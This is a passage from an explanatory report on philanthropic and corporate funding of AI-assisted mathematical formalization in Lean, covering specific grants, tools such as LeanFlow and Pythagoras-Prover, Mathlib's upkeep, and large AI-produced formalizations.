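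They also make the original targets look difficult. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* promised hundreds of statements, and Felix reported a goal of at least 100. About halfway through a two-year grant, the team has 50 and has nearly run out of easy papers, with only four of difficulty 1 left. Browning and colleagues suggest borrowing definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-managed library, but each definition would need careful review, which would be a large part of the work given what the audits found in the team's own statements.

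### Other links, provers and theory

Leykin's project connects Lean to Macaulay2, a program for calculations in algebra. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* describes an interface that would let Lean users call Macaulay2's algorithms and let Macaulay2 users formalize proofs that depend on their calculations. Such a link often suits problems where Macaulay2 can find a certificate that Lean can check. For example, to show that one polynomial is a combination of several others, Macaulay2 can search for the right multipliers, and Lean then only has to check them by multiplying everything out.

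DEEPER works on automated reasoning systems, which derive new facts from old ones until they reach the goal. These systems can easily produce too many irrelevant facts to make progress, so choosing which facts to use next is important. The team will guide those choices by combining neural networks with methods that learn from explicit symbolic data, and then build the results into proof assistants, according to the University of Melbourne's *University researcher awarded $1.5m to advance AI in mathematics* (the figure is in Australian dollars).

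Meka and Kothari are working on the theory of proof search. UCLA lists two test cases. One is finding resolution proofs, which show that a logical formula can never be true. Each step combines two clauses, so that "A or B" and "not A or C" give "B or C", until a contradiction appears. The other is Sidorenko's conjecture, which is still open. It is roughly the claim that, among networks with a given density of connections, random ones contain the fewest copies of any two-sided pattern. Progress on resolution would be useful even if the conjecture remained open, because many verification tools reduce their problems to logical formulas of the kind resolution handles.

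York's grant is the closest of the nine to the fund's aim of verifiable code, and the smallest of those with published amounts. Ribeiro and Soboczenski study reactive programs, such as robot controllers, which keep responding to events. In the University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025), Ribeiro explains that AI would automatically prove the mathematical conjectures involved in checking that such software behaves as intended. Disproving a conjecture is just as useful during design, because it exposes a mistake before anyone deploys the program.

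Two other grants support work beyond Lean. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes Popescu's proposal to build AI assistants for Isabelle, an older proof assistant. They would learn the logical structure of earlier definitions and proofs while keeping full rigor. Vicary and Liò want to design neural networks around ideas from category theory and sheaf theory, two abstract branches of mathematics. The University of Cambridge says such networks "may be able to" capture the symmetries of mathematical objects.

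### LeanFlow and Pythagoras-Prover

EPFL, the Swiss university, received its grant to turn whole mathematical papers into Lean. Its best-documented result so far is a system by Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026), in *LeanFlow*. LeanFlow puts a language model inside a fixed procedure:

1. It maps each passage of the paper to a planned piece of Lean code.
2. The model writes all the definitions and statements, leaving the proofs blank.
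3. A fresh copy of a model compares the statements with the paper and sends back any that have changed the meaning.
4. A conventional program hands out one theorem at a time, keeps a record of failed attempts and moves on only when Lean accepts the proof.

The third step deals with the same weakness as Buzzard's dataset. In one trial without that step, Lean accepted the model's code even though it described functions where the paper had polynomials.

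The team tested LeanFlow on two short papers that apparently nobody had formalized before. One is about Pythagorean triples, and the other proves the Cramér–Wold theorem, that the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a probability distribution. After the statements were ready, each run could call a model up to 2,000 times to complete the proofs.

With Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, the full system finished the two papers in 1,043 and 1,278 calls. Without the program that assigns theorems, Kimi ran out of calls before finishing either paper. GPT-5.5 finished both papers in every version of the test, even with only a command line. But LeanFlow reduced the text GPT-5.5 had to process from 89.9 million to 14.3 million tokens (short chunks of text) on the first paper and from 49.7 million to 25.9 million on the second.

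Results on other tasks were similar. On 145 theorem statements from an existing Lean project, LeanFlow with GPT-5.5 matched the reference statement 75.7% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-5.5 with only a command line. The team calls this a small effect. GPT-5.5 also solved all five projects in a computer science competition with or without the procedure. The team ran each test only once and did not directly compare LeanFlow with M2F, a rival system for formalizing long documents. Still, the results suggest that LeanFlow helps weaker models finish and makes stronger ones cheaper to use. As models improve, its main attractions will probably be the savings and the record linking each statement to the paper.

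Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, instead trained small models that anyone can download. They began with about 800,000 examples that Lean had verified, and trained first on easy problems, then on medium and hard ones. They followed this with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model whenever Lean accepted its proof. They then had another AI model rewrite the problems in five ways, such as simplifying or generalizing them, and the prover wrote its own solutions for further training. Checking every solution in Lean would have taken too much computing, so they checked a random sample of 2,000, of which 87.8% passed.

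The version with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) solved 86.1% of MiniF2F, a standard set of competition-style problems, with 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 167 times larger, solved 82.4% with the same number of attempts. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 93.0%, the best reported score for an open-weight Lean prover that doesn't correct its own failed proofs. It solved only 93 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a harder set from a university competition.

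The researchers also released a version of MiniF2F with altered problems. Every model they tested did worse on it, so high scores on the original may partly reflect familiarity with its wording. On the altered set, the small Pythagoras model roughly equaled the previous leader, Goedel-Prover-V2, which is eight times larger. All these comparisons are with other open provers. Companies such as Axiom Math are already proving recent research theorems, but the small model has the advantage that a research group can run it on a single graphics card.

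### How much the grants added

All three papers acknowledge the fund, but that doesn't show the work needed its money. Researchers thank a funder whether it paid for the whole project or for part of one person's salary. Whether the work needed the grant depends on what would probably have happened without it, and that differs a good deal between projects.

The case for grant funding is strongest for AnnalsChallenge. Others were already building large sets of formal statements. FormalConjectures, which focuses on open problems, had 3,604 by October. ArXivLean goes through recent papers automatically but skips results that need definitions Mathlib lacks. For AnnalsChallenge, Buzzard's team spent ten months writing careful statements and added missing definitions for everyone to use, which brings little academic credit.

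It is less clear whether the database link depended on the grant. Roe and Sutherland were planning it by December 2024 and hoped to start the following summer, so some version might have gone ahead anyway. But Roe posted the plan 25 days after the fund's call for applications and may already have had a grant in mind. The money clearly added Angdinata's post of nearly two years and two workshops of a week each.

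The case that a grant filled a gap is weakest for Pythagoras-Prover, because DeepSeek and several research groups were already releasing open provers and would probably have continued. Even if its data and training recipe help groups with little computing power, the grant will have made a crowded field somewhat easier to enter rather than filled a gap.

The published work is also unrepresentative of the portfolio, because machine-learning papers can appear within months, while an interface between two large programs may have little to show until it works. Grants of up to two years can run into the autumn of 2027, and at this point a failed project would look much the same as one that is going well.

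Use by outsiders will be better evidence of the tools' value than papers or benchmark scores. EPFL has built LeanFlow Web, a browser workspace for Lean proofs, and planned to use it at a hackathon in late November 2026. Its value will be clearer if mathematicians with no connection to the project are still using it a year later.

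## Shared infrastructure and the arrival of AI companies

In July 2025, two months before the AI for Math Fund announced its first awards, Alex Gerko gave $10 million, half to the Lean FRO, the focused research organization that develops Lean, and half to Mathlib. The money helps pay for upkeep, which both will need long after a two-year grant ends.

The gift was also meant to pay for new work on Lean and Mathlib. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the Lean FRO would let people do more of their work with Lean in natural language, and Mathlib would add more mathematics, including definitions useful for programming.

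### Who pays for Lean and Mathlib

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean in 2013, and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023 within Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organizations (FROs). The Lean FRO's *About* page lists Gerko among its funders, along with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Simons Foundation International. Companies have since donated too. Harmonic, a startup whose AI prover uses Lean, announced its first donation in February 2026. In July, Amazon's automated reasoning group announced the largest donation in the FRO's history, which means it gave more than Gerko's $5 million if that counts as a single donation.

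Amazon has its own reasons to keep Lean well maintained. De Moura works at Amazon Web Services, and one of the company's data-sharing services runs privacy software verified in Lean. A company will sometimes pay for a tool that its competitors can also use if its own products depend on it, so Lean needs philanthropy less than it did when Gerko made his gift.

Mathlib has a narrower funding base. Gerko is the only sponsor named on *Building the Digital Foundation of Mathematics*, the website of the Mathlib Initiative, which was set up with his money. $5 million would pay ten people $150,000 a year each for a little over three years.

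### The review queue

Contributors to Mathlib submit code and revise it in response to reviewers' requests until a maintainer accepts it. Submissions have to wait for a reviewer. The Mathlib Initiative, a Renaissance Philanthropy program that officially launched in September 2025, pays people to shorten that wait. It aims to respond within a week in 90% of review rounds.

Even if the Initiative met this target, a contribution that needs five rounds of review could spend almost five weeks waiting for reviewers, on top of the time its author spends on revisions. If each round had an independent 90% chance of a reply within a week, the chance of all five replies coming on time would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Contributors would learn more from the typical time between submission and a final decision.

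The Initiative's website gives no results, so it is unclear whether reviewers are meeting the target. Anyone could easily check, because Mathlib's reviews are public on GitHub, which records the date of every comment.

Paid reviewers also raise the question of who controls the library. Johan Commelin, one of the mathematicians behind Mathlib, said when the Initiative began that the existing maintainers would continue to decide what goes in. Another Lean user, Chris Hughes, worried that outsiders would not distinguish the Initiative from the maintainers, since it would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name. The distinction may also matter less in practice if the Initiative ends up paying the people who do most of the reviewing.

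The community needed outside administrative help. Massot (2025) wrote in *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* that nobody there was competent to handle payroll, hiring and legal questions, or willing to learn. Oliver Nash, who answered questions for the Initiative in the same discussion, said the Initiative could stay at Renaissance indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit. This partly answers the objection about fixed lifetimes, although a program with no end date still needs another donor when the first gift runs out.

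In 2026 the Initiative also announced a project called Formal Frontier, which appears in XTX Markets' *News* alongside the firm's own grants.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The AI for Math Fund is meant to fund work that no single company or university has a reason to do. AI companies have since started doing some of it. In August 2026, an internal Claude model at Anthropic produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Asher (2026) reports in *Formalize everything, now!* that Claude wrote about 13 million lines in 11 days, and that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. By comparison, all of Mathlib was about 2.5 million lines.

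In 2024 Buzzard was starting his own formalization of the theorem, with about £934,000 for five years of work. Even with that funding, he planned only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew in the 1980s.

But Anthropic itself says that the Fermat code is much longer than it needs to be and is not in a form suitable for Mathlib. Fermat's statement involves only whole numbers, so a reader can easily see that the Lean version of the statement is right, and Lean checks the proof. The definitions used along the way only have to be good enough for this one proof, whereas a library's definitions have to work for other problems too. If Claude defined some object too narrowly, the theorem would still be proved, but a mathematician who needed the same object for another problem would have to start again. According to Asher, the code proves its background results only in the special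 cases that Fermat's theorem requires.

The code is also slow to check. Lean takes about five and a half hours to process it on a machine with 96 processor cores. A second check with Comparator, a tool that independently verifies Lean proofs, takes another 15 hours.

### Whether to formalize everything now

The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman has called for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project that would formalize all known mathematics. He compares it to the Human Genome Project and estimates that it would take on the order of 10 billion lines of Lean, or roughly 770 times the Fermat code.

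Asher, who built a search tool for Lean, supports the project because every group now rebuilds the same background. One example is OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A formalization that assumed two results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, took about 33,000 lines. A complete formalization took 1.2 million lines, so background may account for about 97% of the complete version. Asher wants mathematicians to build this background once, in a public library that has one definition of each concept and belongs to no company.

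In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) share the goal but oppose rushing to reach it. In *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, Alonso (2026) summarizes their position as conditional support. Because nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, they think a formal proof of it is worth having only if people can use it to do more mathematics, for example by generalizing a result or finding a better definition. Buzzard praised Anthropic's result and is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof.

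Their most telling evidence comes from sphere packing, the problem of how densely identical balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska, who shares EPFL's grant from the fund, solved it in eight dimensions. A team was already formalizing her proof and related results when the company Math, Inc. formalized them with AI in February 2026. The team found that cleaning up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case wasn't worth the effort, so it discarded that code and continued with its own version, still with a lot of help from AI.

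Avigad and colleagues accept that a formal proof of a new result can be valuable even if nobody reuses it. They call the prose proof that came with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version settled most doubts about whether the solution was correct.

They also make the stronger claim that a bad formalization of existing results is worse than none. They fear that huge unused libraries would discourage good research and set the field back by decades. The evidence for this is weaker. In both the Fermat and sphere-packing cases, the careful project continued after the company's announcement. And if AI makes code easy to discard and rewrite, a bad first version does limited harm. Bad definitions are more dangerous once other work depends on them, because replacing them can break all of that work. That is a good reason to settle the most widely used definitions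 first, but not to delay formalizing papers that few others will build on.

At least two of the seven people who signed the post have a stake in this money. Nash speaks for the Mathlib Initiative. Buzzard's dataset has a grant from the fund, and 11 days after the post appeared, Imperial announced a new XTX-funded laboratory for him. The signatories say they do not represent any organization, but the money supports the careful approach that the post recommends. Anthropic and Asher also say that the Fermat code would be hard to build on, so that claim does not depend on the signatories alone.

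The proposal to formalize everything leaves open how 10 billion lines of code would be reviewed. Lean would check the proofs, but the definitions and theorem statements would still need review. If these made up 5% of the code, and a reviewer could get through 1,000 lines a day for 250 days a year, the work would take 2,000 person-years. AI would have to do most of it, which is plausible because AI audits of Buzzard's dataset caught mistakes that expert reviewers had missed. Tau Ceti, the AI-managed library, already relies on AI reviewers, while people decide what it should cover.

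### What companies leave undone

The fund's premise no longer holds for formalization in general. Harmonic raised $75 million in 2024 and $120 million a year later, and Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026. These three investments alone are more than 12 times the fund's total. Companies have a reason to formalize theorems even if they give the code away, because the results advertise what their models can do.

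Companies have also started to build libraries. In November 2026 Axiom released a formalization of the whole Stacks Project, an online algebraic geometry reference of about 7,500 pages. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the formalization is about 16 million lines long, and people and AI systems can import its definitions and theorems into their own proofs. Each piece of code links to the matching passage in the original.

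This is much closer to what Avigad and colleagues asked for than the Fermat proof was, and it came less than three weeks after their post. If mathematicians outside Axiom adopt the library, it will be hard to argue that companies produce only code that nobody can reuse. Adoption will depend on how well the library's definitions fit Mathlib's, and on whether Axiom keeps it working as Lean changes.

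Companies have less reason to do the checking and upkeep. Google DeepMind has published *Formal Papers*, an open collection of research papers formalized by AI. Google DeepMind warns that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers. It also says the collection is not an officially supported Google product, so users have no promise that anyone will maintain it.

OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-generated code needs some tests before a reader can rely on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on this release. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. As companies publish more in Lean, the people who maintain the checker and examine the definitions become more important.

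Companies get attention for announcing theorems but very little for reviewing other people's definitions. Funding Mathlib's upkeep therefore meets the fund's first criterion, that the work would be unlikely to happen otherwise, more easily than funding another prover.

Shared infrastructure may also be safer to fund while AI is improving this quickly. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor offer a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from what Mathlib already includes. Early in 2026 they needed specialized workflows to do this, but by November those were largely unnecessary. A workflow funded by a two-year grant could become obsolete before the grant ends, whereas every definition added to Mathlib increases the number of papers the prompts can handle.

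### Other ways to give

XTX also funds mathematicians without going through Renaissance. In October 2026 it gave £5 million for the Langlands Lab at Imperial, which Buzzard leads. The Langlands program is a broad effort to connect fields of mathematics, particularly number theory and analysis. The lab aims to produce new results verified in Lean, papers that make them accessible to other mathematicians, and free interactive tools for working through difficult proofs, according to Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026).

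The gift is roughly ten times the size of the fund's average grant. A direct gift makes sense when a donor already knows whom to support, and Renaissance's playbook advises paying an existing team if that team can solve the problem. An open call makes it easier to find people the donor has never heard of.

The lab's explanatory tools may depend more on philanthropy than its new theorems do. AI companies are already proving large numbers of theorems, but Avigad and colleagues found most of OpenAI's prose write-ups impenetrable. Tools that help people understand such proofs would fill a gap the companies have left.

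In the same month, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million to the foundation, as much as Gerko gave to Mathlib. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) links the pledge to anger among mathematicians and quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done".

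A company may therefore pay for a public good to repair its relations with people it has upset, even if its products do not depend on the result. The fund's premise leaves this motive out. The motive is probably less dependable than Amazon's interest in Lean, since the pressure to give may fade with the controversy.

### XTX's stake in Anthropic

XTX appears to have made money from Anthropic, one of the companies that now compete with the fund's grantees. XTX's news page links to a Financial News story with a headline about the firm "striking gold with Anthropic", which it would be unlikely to promote if it had never held a stake. Searches in early December 2026 found no figures for the stake or the profit.

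The firm invests widely in AI. Its investment arm, XTX Ventures, backs technical founders, mostly in a company's early years, according to its page *Investing in exceptional founders and their businesses*. F4 Fund's *XTX Ventures* lists some of the arm's holdings, including the AI chip companies Groq and Tenstorrent and the self-driving company Wayve. The list doesn't include Anthropic, so XTX may have invested in it through another part of the business.

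The gains from Anthropic could be large. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reported in November that Anthropic was about to go public and that Jane Street, another trading firm, stood to profit from shares it had bought cheaply in 2024. This does not show how much XTX made.

The $31.5 million committed to the fund is less than 2% of XTX's 2025 profit after tax. Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* puts that profit at £1.71 billion, and Gerko owns about 75% of the group.

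The grants would also be a poor way to raise the value of the stake. If XTX owned 0.1% of Anthropic, the grants would have to add $31.5 billion to Anthropic's value before XTX earned its money back. Anthropic's competitors can also use the same open tools and data. XTX does have a broader interest in better AI, as an investor and as a firm that trades with machine learning. This could make it more enthusiastic about subjects such as AI reasoning than about mathematics done without AI.

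A conflict could still arise over a particular grant, for instance if an applicant wanted to build a free alternative to a product sold by a company XTX had invested in. Renaissance could make such cases easier to spot by publishing XTX's relevant holdings next to the list of grants.
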